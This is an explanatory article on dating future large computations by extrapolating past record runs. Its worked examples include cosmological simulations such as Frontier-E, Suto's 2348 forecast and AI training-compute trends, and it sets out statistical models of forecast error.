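# Forecasting when very large simulations become feasible by extrapolating past computing records

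## What is being forecast when someone dates a very large simulation?

Trend extrapolation in computing is a way to estimate when a computation too large for today's machines will become possible. The forecaster fits a growth curve to the largest computations of past years and extends it to find the year when it reaches the size in question. People have used this method to forecast when they could simulate universes, aircraft, living cells and brains, and they now use it for AI training runs as well. A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input.

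A forecast of when a very large simulation will be feasible can mean several things. "We will be able to simulate a whole cell by 2040" might be about the speed of a computer, the number of atoms in the simulation or the total arithmetic it takes. "Able" might mean that a fast enough machine will exist, that somebody will pay for the run, or that a team will have finished it and checked the result. The dates for these readings can be years apart.

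### The arithmetic of a run

Scientific programs mostly work on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10^23. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total arithmetic in a computation is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Everyday usage blurs the two. For instance, an explainer by the US Department of Energy gives the speed of a person with pen and paper as "1 FLOP", meaning one sum a second. It puts a modern personal computer's processor at about 150 gigaFLOP/s, where giga means 10^9. The larger prefixes are tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18), so an exascale machine, which reaches 10^18 FLOP/s, is as fast as nearly seven million such processors combined.

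Anyone who extrapolates the speed of the fastest computer has to choose a measure of speed, because the same machine can run at very different speeds on different tests. Theoretical peak is the rate a machine would reach if every arithmetic circuit were busy on every tick of the clock, which it never reaches in practice. The TOP500 list, which has ranked supercomputers since 1993, uses LINPACK, a test in which the machine solves a very large system of linear equations. For LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that took first place in June 2026, TOP500 (2026) gives a peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s and a LINPACK speed of 2.198 exaFLOP/s. On a test closer to the memory-heavy work of real applications, LineShine runs at 0.022 exaFLOP/s, a hundredth of its LINPACK speed. On another test, which allows less precise numbers, it reaches 7.92 exaFLOP/s and ranks fourth in the world.

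The share of peak speed that a computation attains is its utilisation. Even on LINPACK it varies a good deal: in TOP500's table for June 2026 the five exascale machines range from 51 to 82 per cent. With the utilisation in hand, the total arithmetic of a run is a simple product:

total FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × running time

Take Frontier-E, a simulation of the universe that Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale*, describe. It follows four trillion particles, half of them standing for gas and half for dark matter. The team ran it on 9,000 nodes of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Those nodes have a combined peak of 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s at the precision the code mainly uses. The code sustained 4.205 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a utilisation of about 24 per cent, and the run lasted 196 hours, or 705,600 seconds:

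1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 0.244 × 705,600 s ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

That answer is rough and probably somewhat high. The team measured the sustained speed early in the simulated history, when matter was spread evenly and every processor had about the same amount of work. Later the matter clumped and the load became uneven. Analysing and storing results also took about a seventh of the running time.

For AI the corresponding quantity is training compute, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines as the number of FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates many of these totals because developers often don't publish them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. Its developers reported about 2,500 days of work on a single V100 graphics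 chip. At a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The assumed 30 per cent introduces only a modest error, because large training runs typically fall between 30 and 50 per cent. Estimates are much less certain when the hardware and duration are also guesses. For such cases, including GPT-4, Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval that extends a factor of 31 in either direction. Some of the past data behind a growth curve are therefore estimates themselves. Epoch AI also counts all operations equally, regardless of numerical precision, so a FLOP in one run may demand less of the hardware than a FLOP in another.

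### Speed, problem size and total computation

Problem size is the number of elements a simulation follows, such as particles, atoms, grid points or neurons. Scientists like to announce this figure, but it grows more slowly than the amount of arithmetic the simulation requires.

Suppose a program simulates the air in a room by dividing it into a million cubic cells, 100 along each side. It updates every cell at each of 1,000 time steps, which makes a billion updates. Halving the width of the cells gives 200 along each side and eight million in all. The time steps must also be half as long, because in most programs of this sort the calculation becomes unstable if a wave crosses more than about one cell in a single step. The program therefore needs 2,000 steps to cover the same period and makes 16 billion updates, which is sixteen times the work for twice the detail.

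This rule also applies to earthquake simulations, where detail is measured by the highest frequency of shaking that a simulation captures. A computational mathematician quoted in the Exascale Computing Project's *EQSIM and RAJA* gives the same factor of 16 for each doubling of that frequency. He estimates that going from the 1 to 2 hertz of older simulations to 10 hertz is around 1,000 times harder.

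Turned round, the rule shows how little detail a faster machine buys. If the total computation rises a thousandfold, the number of cells can rise only about 180-fold, and the spacing becomes between five and six times finer. Three people who extrapolate the same history of simulations, one by arithmetic, one by cells and one by spacing, will draw three curves of very different steepness. All of them can be right, provided nobody uses the slope of one curve to date a milestone on another. (A milestone here is a stated size or speed whose first attainment can be dated, such as 10^18 FLOP/s.)

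The exponent is different for other kinds of computation. For the most common type of language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so doubling both quadruples the work. The physics in a simulation can also matter more than the number of elements. Frontiere and colleagues ran a second version of their simulation with gravity alone. It had half as many particles, which would put the two runs almost side by side on a chart of particle counts. But it finished in just under 12 hours, a sixteenth of the time the full version took, because gas, stars and black holes require far more calculation and much shorter time steps.

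Counts of elements can also mislead because they don't include the number of time steps. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) describes a turbulence code that ran on Frontier with 32,768 grid points along each side, or about 35 trillion in total, nearly nine times the number of particles in Frontier-E. The team measured the code's speed by dividing the number of grid points by the time for one step. The total computation would also depend on how many steps a scientific result takes, which this measure doesn't include.

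Total computation can also grow faster than machine speed because people let their machines run for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the training compute of leading AI models grew 4.8 times a year. With the length of the run fixed at one year, so that only the speed of the hardware in use could vary, the estimate falls to 3.2 times a year. The ranges of uncertainty just overlap (4.1 to 5.6 and 2.3 to 4.3), but longer runs probably supplied part of the growth. A developer can lengthen a run from one month to four, but cannot keep lengthening runs for decades.

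### What "feasible" can mean

In the weakest sense, a simulation is feasible once a machine exists that could run it. Even this definition needs a time limit, because larger simulations become possible if someone is prepared to wait longer. Frontier-E took eight days on more than 95 per cent of Frontier. A simulation with ten times as much arithmetic could have run on the same machine in about 80 days, if it fitted into memory. Feasibility also depends on software. Frontiere and colleagues estimate that their run would have taken roughly a year on Frontier's ordinary processors alone, without code written for its graphics processors.

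In a stronger sense, a simulation is feasible only if it is also affordable. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Frontier, describes a decade of argument that exascale was achievable in "technology, productivity, and affordability". In 2018 the Department of Energy announced that it would commit up to $1.8 billion to the hardware. The same account, from the time of Frontier's installation, said private companies were unlikely to have the budgets or the business case for machines of that class. By November 2026, however, most new hardware was going to commercial AI data centres, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* reports. Affordability can change abruptly when a new kind of buyer appears, and no one could have predicted this change from records of past machine speeds.

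In the strictest sense, a simulation is feasible when someone has run it and the result is scientifically valid. Fu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used both criteria to make their case for a supercomputing prize in *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows*. Their simulation of the flow around turbine blades sustained 115.8 petaFLOP/s, and its results agreed with detailed experiments, which gave evidence of validity that the speed alone could not.

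A valid result can come years after the machine that produces it. Frontier became the first exascale computer in 2022, and in November of that year the Department of Energy's *Launching a New Class of U.S. Supercomputing* (2022) described teams still validating their applications on it. The Frontier-E simulation was planned as a showpiece for exascale machines, but the paper on it did not appear until 2025. A forecaster who correctly predicted when the machine would arrive would still have been about three years early for the published simulation.

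### Record runs, doubling times and logarithmic plots

An extrapolation uses a series of record runs, each the largest simulation or training run of its kind up to its date. How far a run stands out depends on which kinds of simulation are in the series. Frontier-E had more than 15 times as many particles as any earlier simulation that included gas, but its size is unremarkable if the series also includes gravity-only simulations, which had already reached trillions of particles.

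Records also rise in steps, with flat stretches between them. In July 2026 *OpenCosmo* (2026), a paper on sharing the data, still called Frontier-E's gas run the largest of its type. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), LineShine kept first place in November with an unchanged score, on a list with only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. A flat stretch like this may mean that growth has slowed, or equally that the large new machines are in data centres whose owners do not submit them to the list.

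Over longer periods many of these series have grown roughly exponentially, which means that they multiply by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The usual way to state the pace is the doubling time:

doubling time = years elapsed ÷ log₂(growth factor)

According to the Department of Energy's list of firsts, the Cray-2 passed one gigaFLOP/s in 1985 and Roadrunner reached one petaFLOP/s in 2008. That is a factor of a million, or just under 20 doublings, in 23 years, which gives a doubling time of about 14 months. The doubling time depends on the end points chosen. Between the CDC 6600, which the same list puts at three megaFLOP/s in 1964, and the Cray-2, it was two and a half years. Epoch AI's figure for growth in training compute, 4.8 times a year, corresponds to a doubling time of a little over five months.

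Such growth is nearly impossible to read on an ordinary chart. If Roadrunner's speed were a bar one kilometre high, the Cray-2's would be one millimetre high. A logarithmic plot gives every factor of ten, or order of magnitude, the same height on the vertical axis, so the step from one gigaFLOP/s to ten takes as much room as the step from 100 teraFLOP/s to a petaFLOP/s. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter and can be extended with a ruler. The logarithmic scale also makes the fit look closer than it is, since a point that misses the line by a factor of three sits only about half an order of magnitude away from it.

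### Who wants the dates

Supercomputer planners want these forecasts because funding, building and software work all have to start years ahead. The Exascale Computing Project, which prepared American scientific programs to run on exascale computers, began in 2016, six years before the first such computer existed, and brought in over 1,000 researchers.

Scientists tend to start with a simulation and ask which machine could run it. Berkeley Lab's *Assessing Regional Earthquake Risk and Hazards in the Age of Exascale* (2017) reported a 3-hertz simulation of an earthquake on California's Hayward fault that took about 12 hours. The researchers hoped to reach 5 to 10 hertz in five hours or less on an exascale machine, but they didn't name a year. The Computational Infrastructure for Geodynamics (2023) later reported Hayward fault simulations at 8 to 10 hertz on Frontier, within the frequency range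 they had hoped for. This was partly because the program by then used a coarser grid at depth and so needed less arithmetic for the same detail. The requirement, meaning the computation that a target simulation is estimated to need, had fallen while machines were getting faster.

AI forecasters use training compute as a rough guide to what models will be able to do and how many will exceed a given size. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. That is over 300 times as many operations as Frontier-E used, if all operations are counted equally. Extending current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

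Philosophers have the most distant targets. They ask when computers could simulate a human mind, or even whole human histories. Simulating those histories would take many orders of magnitude more computation than any record run.

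## How is a growth trend turned into a date?

In 2003 the cosmologist Yasushi Suto, in *Simulations of Large-Scale Structure in the New Millennium*, worked out when astronomers would be able to simulate every particle of dark matter in a large piece of the universe. (Dark matter is invisible material that astronomers detect only through its gravity.) His answer was December 2348. He was half joking, but he used the standard method, and his sums are short enough to follow line by line. The method has five steps:

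1. Choose a measure of size.
2. Collect the record runs and their dates.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the sizes.
4. Estimate the requirement in the same measure.
5. Solve for the year in which the line reaches the requirement.

### Fitting the line

Suto measured a simulation's size by N, the number of particles. These particles are point masses that represent matter and attract one another by gravity. The choice of measure affects the slope, as it did with cells and grid spacing. For leading AI models from 2010 to 2024, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) found a doubling time of 5.3 months for training compute and 8.9 months for the number of parameters.

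Some measures are also less certain than a count. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, charts each model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR infers this from the model's results on a set of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that every point on the chart is therefore a statistical estimate, which a better analysis could change.

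For his records Suto took only "high-resolution" simulations published in refereed journals. To these he fitted a line of the form

log₁₀(size) = a + b × year

where a sets the height of the line and b, its slope, is the growth in orders of magnitude a year. The usual way to fit such a line is least squares, which picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Because the distances are logarithmic, a run at three times the line's value counts as much as a run at a third of it. Suto's result was

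N = 400 × 10^(0.215 × (year − 1975))

The 400 is the number of particles in a simulation that Miyoshi and Kihara published in 1975, and Suto made his line pass through it exactly. The slope of 0.215 means that N grows tenfold every 4.7 years. The doubling time follows from the slope:

doubling time = log₁₀(2) / b = 0.301 / 0.215 = 1.40 years, or about 17 months

Growth does not necessarily follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and past data can be a weak guide to its shape. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for AI models that answer without writing out their reasoning, fitted three curves to the same points. An exponential accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, a hyperbola for 82 per cent and an ordinary straight line for only 46 per cent. The exponential and the hyperbola fit the past almost equally well but predict very different futures, because a hyperbola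 reaches infinity at a finite date. One reason the paper gives for preferring the exponential is that the hyperbola's date for infinity varied widely when the data changed slightly.

### Solving for the year

To set the requirement, Suto imagined a cube of the universe about 4.6 billion light years on each side. Astronomers know roughly how much dark matter such a cube contains, but nobody knows the mass of a single dark matter particle, so he tried two values. If each particle has a mass of 1 keV (an electron's mass is 511 keV), the cube holds about 10^83 of them.

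The gap between the present size and the requirement, in orders of magnitude, is D. The line closes b orders of magnitude of it each year, so

waiting time = D / b

Suto's trend line gives 4.2 × 10^8 particles, or 10^8.62, for 2003. The gap to 10^83 particles is 83 − 8.62 = 74.38 orders of magnitude. At 0.215 orders of magnitude per year, closing it takes 74.38 / 0.215 = 345.9 years, which gives a date of 2348.9, or December 2348. His other candidate particle, with a mass of 10^−5 eV, is 10^8 times lighter, so the cube holds 10^8 times as many. This adds eight orders of magnitude to the gap and 8 / 0.215 = 37.2 years to the wait, which moves the date to February 2386.

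Suto remarked that he had "not yet checked the above arithmetic", but it is right. Giving the date to the month is part of the joke, since 10^83 is a rounded number and doubling it would move the date by 17 months. He also doubted that anyone would still be using particle-based methods after hundreds of years, and his calculation ignores any physical limits on computing.

### What an error does to the date

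If the requirement is wrong by k orders of magnitude, the date moves by k / b years. On Suto's slope, each factor of ten moves the date by 4.7 years, so even large errors in the requirement have a surprisingly small effect. He was unsure of the particle's mass by a factor of 100 million, which changed a wait of 346 years by only 37. Faster growth reduces the effect further. With a doubling time of 5.3 months, b is 0.68, and a requirement ten times too low makes the date only a year and a half too early.

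This is somewhat reassuring when the requirement is a matter of judgement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used METR's time horizons to forecast when an AI model would manage software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. One reason for choosing a month was that new employees start to be useful after about that long. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an estimated horizon of four minutes. Going from four minutes to 167 hours takes 11.3 doublings. At the paper's rate of one doubling every seven months, that gives a date of October 2029, close to the paper's central estimate of mid-2029. Using a working year instead of a month would make the date 25 months later.

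An error in the present size has the same effect as an error in the requirement. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated the cost of training runs both from the price of buying and powering the hardware and from the price of renting it. By both methods, costs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude. But the rental estimates were twice as high on average, and at that growth rate a factor of two shifts the forecast date by nine or ten months. The paper forecast that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027, or sooner, because its preferred estimates might be too low.

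An error in the slope is worse, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion. If the fitted slope is 20 per cent too steep, the forecaster divides D by 1.2b instead of b and gets a waiting time about 17 per cent too short. A forecast wait of ten or fifteen years would then be two or three years too short, and Suto's 346 years would be 69 years too short.

Even careful researchers could make an error of that size, since competent people have published different slopes for the same quantity. *Simulating Large-scale Structure*, an earlier conference paper, gave the growth in particle numbers as a factor of 100 per decade, or 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Springel, White and colleagues (2005), in *Simulating the joint evolution of quasars, galaxies and their large-scale distribution*, found a doubling time of 16.5 months, or a slope of 0.219. The table starts each slope from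 the value of Suto's line in 2003 and also shows the result if his slope was 20 per cent too steep.

| Slope (orders of magnitude a year) | Year of 10^12 particles | Year of 10^83 particles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.219 (Springel and colleagues) | 2018 | 2342 |
| 0.215 (Suto) | 2018 | 2348 |
| 0.200 (*Simulating Large-scale Structure*) | 2019 | 2374 |
| 0.179 (Suto's slope divided by 1.2) | 2021 | 2418 |

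For the trillion-particle simulation the choice among the three published slopes hardly matters. For the distant target it is worth 32 years.

The waiting-time formula can also be used to check other people's dates. Springel and colleagues had just completed the Millennium Simulation, with 10^10 particles, and wrote that extrapolating past progress would give simulations with about 10^20 particles around 2035. At 0.219 orders of magnitude a year, that ten-order increase would take 46 years, so their own doubling time implies a date of about 2050. Reaching 10^20 particles by 2035 would require the number of particles to double about every 11 months.

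### Starting from the line or from the latest record

D needs a starting point, and the latest record rarely sits exactly on the fitted line. *Scaling Laws in the Distribution of Galaxies* reports that the largest cosmological simulation when Suto wrote had more than 10^9 particles, and dates it to 2002. His line gives 2.6 × 10^8 for that year. The record was therefore about four times the line's value, or nearly three years ahead of it, and starting from the record would have made every forecast date earlier by that amount. The difference is trivial for a date in the 2340s but not for one in the 2010s.

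Whether to start from the trend line or the latest record depends on whether a record's lead over the line will last. Starting from the line assumes that later records will fall back to it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead treat each year's surprise as permanent, as in a random walk, and so start from the latest observation. In tests on the past costs of 53 technologies, they found this more accurate on average than extending a fitted line, especially for short-range forecasts. But they used ordinary yearly costs. A record is the most extreme run of its time, so there is more reason to expect the next one to be less exceptional.

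Springel and colleagues finished the Millennium Simulation in 2004, by their own account well ahead of the trend. On Suto's line, a simulation of that size was not due until 2009. The team rewrote its program to save memory, then filled almost all the memory of a large German supercomputer for 28 days. Part of such a lead can last, because other groups can use the better program. The rest came from having nearly a whole machine for a month, which nobody can repeat on a bigger scale until there is a bigger machine. Anyone who extrapolates from such a run at the usual slope assumes that later teams will be just as exceptional.

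An even clearer case comes from AI. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. At the time, training compute was thought to be doubling every few months. By rough estimates, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million to train and GPT-3 about $4.6 million, which suggests that AlphaGo Zero was so far above the trend because its developer was willing to spend an unusual amount on one project. When the latest record is this far above the trend, it is safer to extrapolate from the fitted line than from the record. When the lead is smaller, it makes sense to calculate a date from each starting point and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

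### Records or all runs

Records are a selected sample. A run enters the series only if it is larger than every earlier run, which favours projects with unusual budgets or unusual access to a machine. If the sizes are estimates, as they often are for AI, this also favours runs whose size was overestimated. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to records because a few outliers can dominate the result.

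For example, including AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master in the paper's data reduces the number of record runs between 2016 and 2022 from nine to seven, because they set the record so high that later runs that would otherwise have counted fell short of it. Their effect on the slope is less clear, because the paper is inconsistent. According to its text, including the two programs lengthens the doubling time to a year, but its table gives 8.5 months with them and 7.5 without.

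A forecaster who fits a trend only to the dates when records were set will also miss an ongoing stall, because a stall adds no new points to pull the line down. One remedy is to add the standing record at today's date as a final point.

Fitting a trend to all runs avoids most of these problems, but it estimates when an ordinary run will reach a milestone, and the first run may get there much earlier. Sevilla and colleagues found that the largest AI projects from late 2015 onward started two to three orders of magnitude above the trend for the rest. At the ordinary trend's doubling time of 5.7 months, that is a lead of three to five years. Training compute grew more slowly among the largest models, doubling about every 10 months. The division into groups was partly subjective, because the team picked out the large models by eye and then chose a numerical threshold to match. But moving the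 threshold only changed the large models' doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

Even "all runs" includes only the runs recorded in a particular database. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a list of notable AI models, and being expensive to train is one of the ways a model can qualify. Many small models are not on the list, so the paper warns that its forecasts of how many models will exceed a given size are probably too low, especially for sizes well below the largest.

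In cosmology, the equivalent choice is which programs to include. Springel and colleagues left out simulations that use a simple method of calculating gravity that needs little computation, because these show much less spatial detail for the same number of particles. *DEUS Full Observable ΛCDM Universe Simulation* (2012) later plotted its own runs, made with another type of program, against Springel's trend line. In such a comparison, a run can appear to be ahead of the trend partly because its particles took less computation to simulate.

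### Which years, and which date for each run

A trend fitted to a longer period is less affected by noise but slower to reflect a change in the growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months afterwards, so a single trend line through both periods would match neither rate.

Smaller changes to the window also matter. They get a doubling time of 3.7 months for September 2012 to December 2017 and 4.5 months for December 2017 to February 2022. For the whole period they get 5.7 months, slower than either part, because the line for the earlier years ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the line for the later years starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. A single line fitted across that drop is flatter. A thousandfold increase takes 3.1 years at a doubling time of 3.7 months and 4.7 years at 5.7 months.

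The forecast of month-long AI tasks is just as sensitive. Using data from 2019 to 2025, the paper gives an 80 per cent interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. If the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date could be as early as the start of 2027. The paper reports low confidence in the faster trend because it is based on only seven models.

Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that long windows give better forecasts. Their forecast errors shrank when they used 16 years of past costs instead of four, roughly as expected if each technology improves at a constant rate. The pattern was much the same with windows of up to 35 years, although only five technologies had enough data for the longest. A sensible default is therefore to use the whole record unless there is a known reason for a change of pace, such as the arrival of deep learning in AI around 2010, and not just a run of fast years.

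The weakness of a long window is that the earliest points carry a lot of weight. Farmer and Lafond estimate growth as the average of the yearly changes, in which everything between the first and last observations cancels out. Least squares uses every point, but those at the ends still have the most leverage. Suto began in 1975 with 400 particles. *The Horizon Run N-body Simulation* (2008) starts the history with a 300-particle simulation by the cosmologist James Peebles in 1970, and lists another from 1975 with 1,500. A line from Suto's starting point to the billion-particle record of 2002 has a slope of 0.237, and a line from Peebles's has a slope of 0.204. Extended from the 2002 record, the two lines reach 10^83 particles in 2314 and 2365, so the choice of first simulation changes the date by about 50 years.

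Each run also needs a date. Springel and colleagues plotted simulations by year of publication, so their own appears at 2005 although they finished it in 2004. If every paper took a year to appear, the slope would be the same and the forecast would give the year of publication, one year after the run. But larger runs produce more data and may take longer to analyse. If the delay grows with the size of the run, publication dates make growth look slower than it was, and the resulting error increases the further ahead the forecast extends.

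## How large an error should be expected?

Dividing the gap by the slope gives a single year but doesn't show whether it might be wrong by one year or by ten. The likely error depends partly on whether a record's lead over the trend line fades or lasts, which also determined the best starting point for the forecast. If such leads last, each new surprise shifts every future date in the forecast.

### A fixed line or a random walk

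These two possibilities correspond to two statistical models. Let y(t) be the logarithm of the size in year t, and let μ be the average growth per year, which is the slope b of the fitted line. The first model is a fixed line with noise around it:

y(t) = a + μt + noise(t)

Each year's noise affects only that year, so a forecaster who knew the trend line could predict the size 20 years ahead as accurately as next year's. If sizes typically scatter around the line by 0.2 orders of magnitude, and the line rises by 0.3 a year, the scatter shifts a date by about eight months, however distant the date is. In practice the forecaster has to estimate the slope, which adds an error that grows with the length of the forecast.

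The second model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + noise(t)

Now suppose each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. The drift, μ, is still the average yearly growth. Because good and bad years partly cancel, the sum of the shocks after τ years has a standard deviation of σ√τ, where σ is the standard deviation of one year's noise. The typical error after 25 years is therefore five times the typical error after one year, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

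The usual statistical tests can rarely show directly which model is right, because they need longer records than most technologies have. Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk because it forecast better and gave them a way to combine errors from different horizons. An earlier study of similar data used fixed trend lines and needed ad hoc assumptions to combine these errors.

### Testing the random walk on past costs

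Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which collects past costs from published sources. The main criterion for including a technology was that data were available. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies, and they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals. The other 14 include transistors, memory chips, solar panels, DNA sequencing, Japanese beer and American milk. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year and the cost of milk by about 2 per cent.

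The test was a hindcast, a forecast made with only the data available at a past date and then scored against what followed. For each technology, Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of costs, averaged the five yearly changes and projected that average forward from the latest cost. They did this from every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. Six years is a very short record, but using so few left more data for scoring.

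Some technologies are much noisier than others, so they divided each error by the noise in the same six years. This put beer and memory chips on one scale. If costs follow a random walk with independent shocks, theory predicts that

average squared error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the forecaster's imperfect knowledge of the drift. An average of m changes has a standard error of σ/√m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake for τ years, so it contributes τσ/√m to the final error, or τ²σ²/m when squared.

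The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. Beyond that point, not knowing the true growth rate matters more than all the future shocks combined. A long record therefore helps most with distant dates, though it can never remove the first term. (A further factor, (m − 1)/(m − 3), allows for the fact that σ is also an estimate. It doubles the predicted squared error when m is 5 and hardly matters when m is 30.)

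The real errors grew with the horizon in roughly the way the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large. One explanation is that shocks are not independent, and a better year than expected tends to follow another. This can happen for a dull reason: many of the costs are averages over a year, and averaging a random walk in this way makes successive changes look related. Farmer and Lafond allowed for it by carrying part of each shock into the following year:

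noise(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

Here v(t) is a fresh shock and θ is the fraction carried over. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well for forecasts three to 20 years ahead. They were a little low for one and two years ahead, but within the range expected by chance. For long forecasts, this correction multiplies the squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or about 1.9.

Farmer and Lafond generated 10,000 artificial data sets from their model and made the same forecasts on each, to check the spread of the errors as well as their average size. The real errors differed from the predicted distribution no more than the artificial errors often did. With θ = 0, the model failed this test badly.

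This is good evidence, because adjusting a single number made the predicted errors closely match the real ones across many horizons. But Farmer and Lafond chose that number, θ = 0.63, to produce the match. When they estimated θ from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, and the model failed the test with that value. The larger value may be compensating for another error in the model, and they accept that using one θ for every technology is probably a mistake.

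The errors were also slightly biased at long horizons, with progress tending to be slower than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, the bias was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, there was some evidence that it was real, but this evidence came from fewer technologies.

Their forecast for solar panels shows how wide the resulting ranges are. Their central forecast, based on 33 yearly changes and costs falling by about 10 per cent a year, was that the price would drop by about 80 per cent between 2013 and 2030. Yet they gave a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a 95 per cent range for 2030 from about an eighth of the central forecast to eight times that forecast.

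### Would production be a better guide than time?

All of this assumes that progress depends on time. A popular alternative, which engineers call Wright's law or the experience curve, is that progress depends on how much people have made. In a 1936 study of aeroplanes, Wright found that the cost of each plane fell by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubled. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used hindcasts of 51 products and technologies to compare this rule with steady exponential progress over time, which they call Moore's law after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

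They found that the two rules tend to perform similarly, and the algebra explains why. Under Wright's law,

change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + noise

where ω is negative if experience lowers costs. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by the same amount r each year, the log cost changes by ωr a year on average. That is exactly a random walk with drift μ = ωr, and even the formula for the error is the same. In most of the data, cumulative production did grow smoothly and exponentially, so there was little to separate the two rules.

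Wright's law has done better in other tests. *Forecasting technological innovation* (2012) reported that forecasts based on production were more accurate than forecasts based on time, even on randomly chosen subsets of its data. Lafond and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which the experience curve was far superior. But such hindcasts, including those by Alberth and by Lafond and colleagues, usually apply Wright's law to actual production figures from the forecast period. A forecaster would have to predict those figures too, which would add error.

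The choice between a time trend and Wright's law matters if the pace of production changes. If spending on computer chips stopped growing, a time trend would predict that the cost of a FLOP would keep falling at the old rate, whereas Wright's law would predict a slowdown. The slowdown prediction assumes that production causes costs to fall, but Lafond and colleagues point out that falling costs may instead increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. For a forecast that assumes production will keep growing at its usual pace, a time trend is just as accurate and more convenient.

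### From an error in size to an error in date

The formula so far gives the error in the size forecast for a chosen year. Forecasting the year for a chosen size instead means estimating when the random walk will first reach a milestone D orders of magnitude away.

If the walk moves in many small steps with a known drift, this is a standard problem in probability, and the waiting time has what statisticians call an inverse Gaussian distribution. Its mean and variance are

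mean = D/μ

variance = Dσ²/μ³

The mean is the same as the simple waiting time. A rough calculation confirms the variance. After D/μ years, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of σ√(D/μ) orders of magnitude. Growth covers μ orders of magnitude a year, so dividing by μ converts the noise into years, and squaring gives Dσ²/μ³.

In an example with invented round numbers, the milestone is 1,000 times larger than the current record, so D = 3. Growth averages 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which is a doubling time of about a year, and σ is 0.2. The mean waiting time is 3/0.3 = 10 years. The variance is 3 × 0.04/0.027 = 4.4, so the standard deviation is 2.1 years. The milestone has a 5 per cent chance of arriving within 6.9 years and a 5 per cent chance of taking more than 13.8. The range extends further on the late side because a run of slow growth delays the milestone, which leaves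 more time for further shocks.

Next, suppose the forecaster estimated the drift from 20 yearly changes. The estimate's standard error is 0.2/√20, or about 0.045. The wait is 8.7 years if the true drift is one standard error above the estimate and 11.8 years if it is one standard error below. Adding this uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the wait to about 2.6 years. The table also shows the range when shocks carry over from year to year as much as Farmer and Lafond found.

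| Sources of error in the invented example | 5 per cent chance of a shorter wait than | 5 per cent chance of a longer wait than |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, with the drift known | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| Future shocks and a drift estimated from 20 yearly changes | 6.6 years | 15.4 years |
| The same, with shocks that carry over (θ = 0.63) | 5.7 years | 18.2 years |

For a much more distant milestone, most of the uncertainty comes from error in the estimated drift. If D were 30 instead of 3, the mean wait would be 100 years. Future shocks alone would give a standard deviation of 6.7 years. Including the error from estimating the drift from the same 20 changes would raise it to about 16 years, before allowing for shocks that carry over.

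The invented example also leaves open how noisy real growth is. Rearranging the variance gives a convenient form:

standard deviation of the wait = (σ/μ) × √(expected wait)

The expected error depends only on the ratio of noise to growth and the length of the wait. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with the noise σ roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement plus a small constant. So faster growth brings a given milestone nearer, but it doesn't make a ten-year forecast more reliable.

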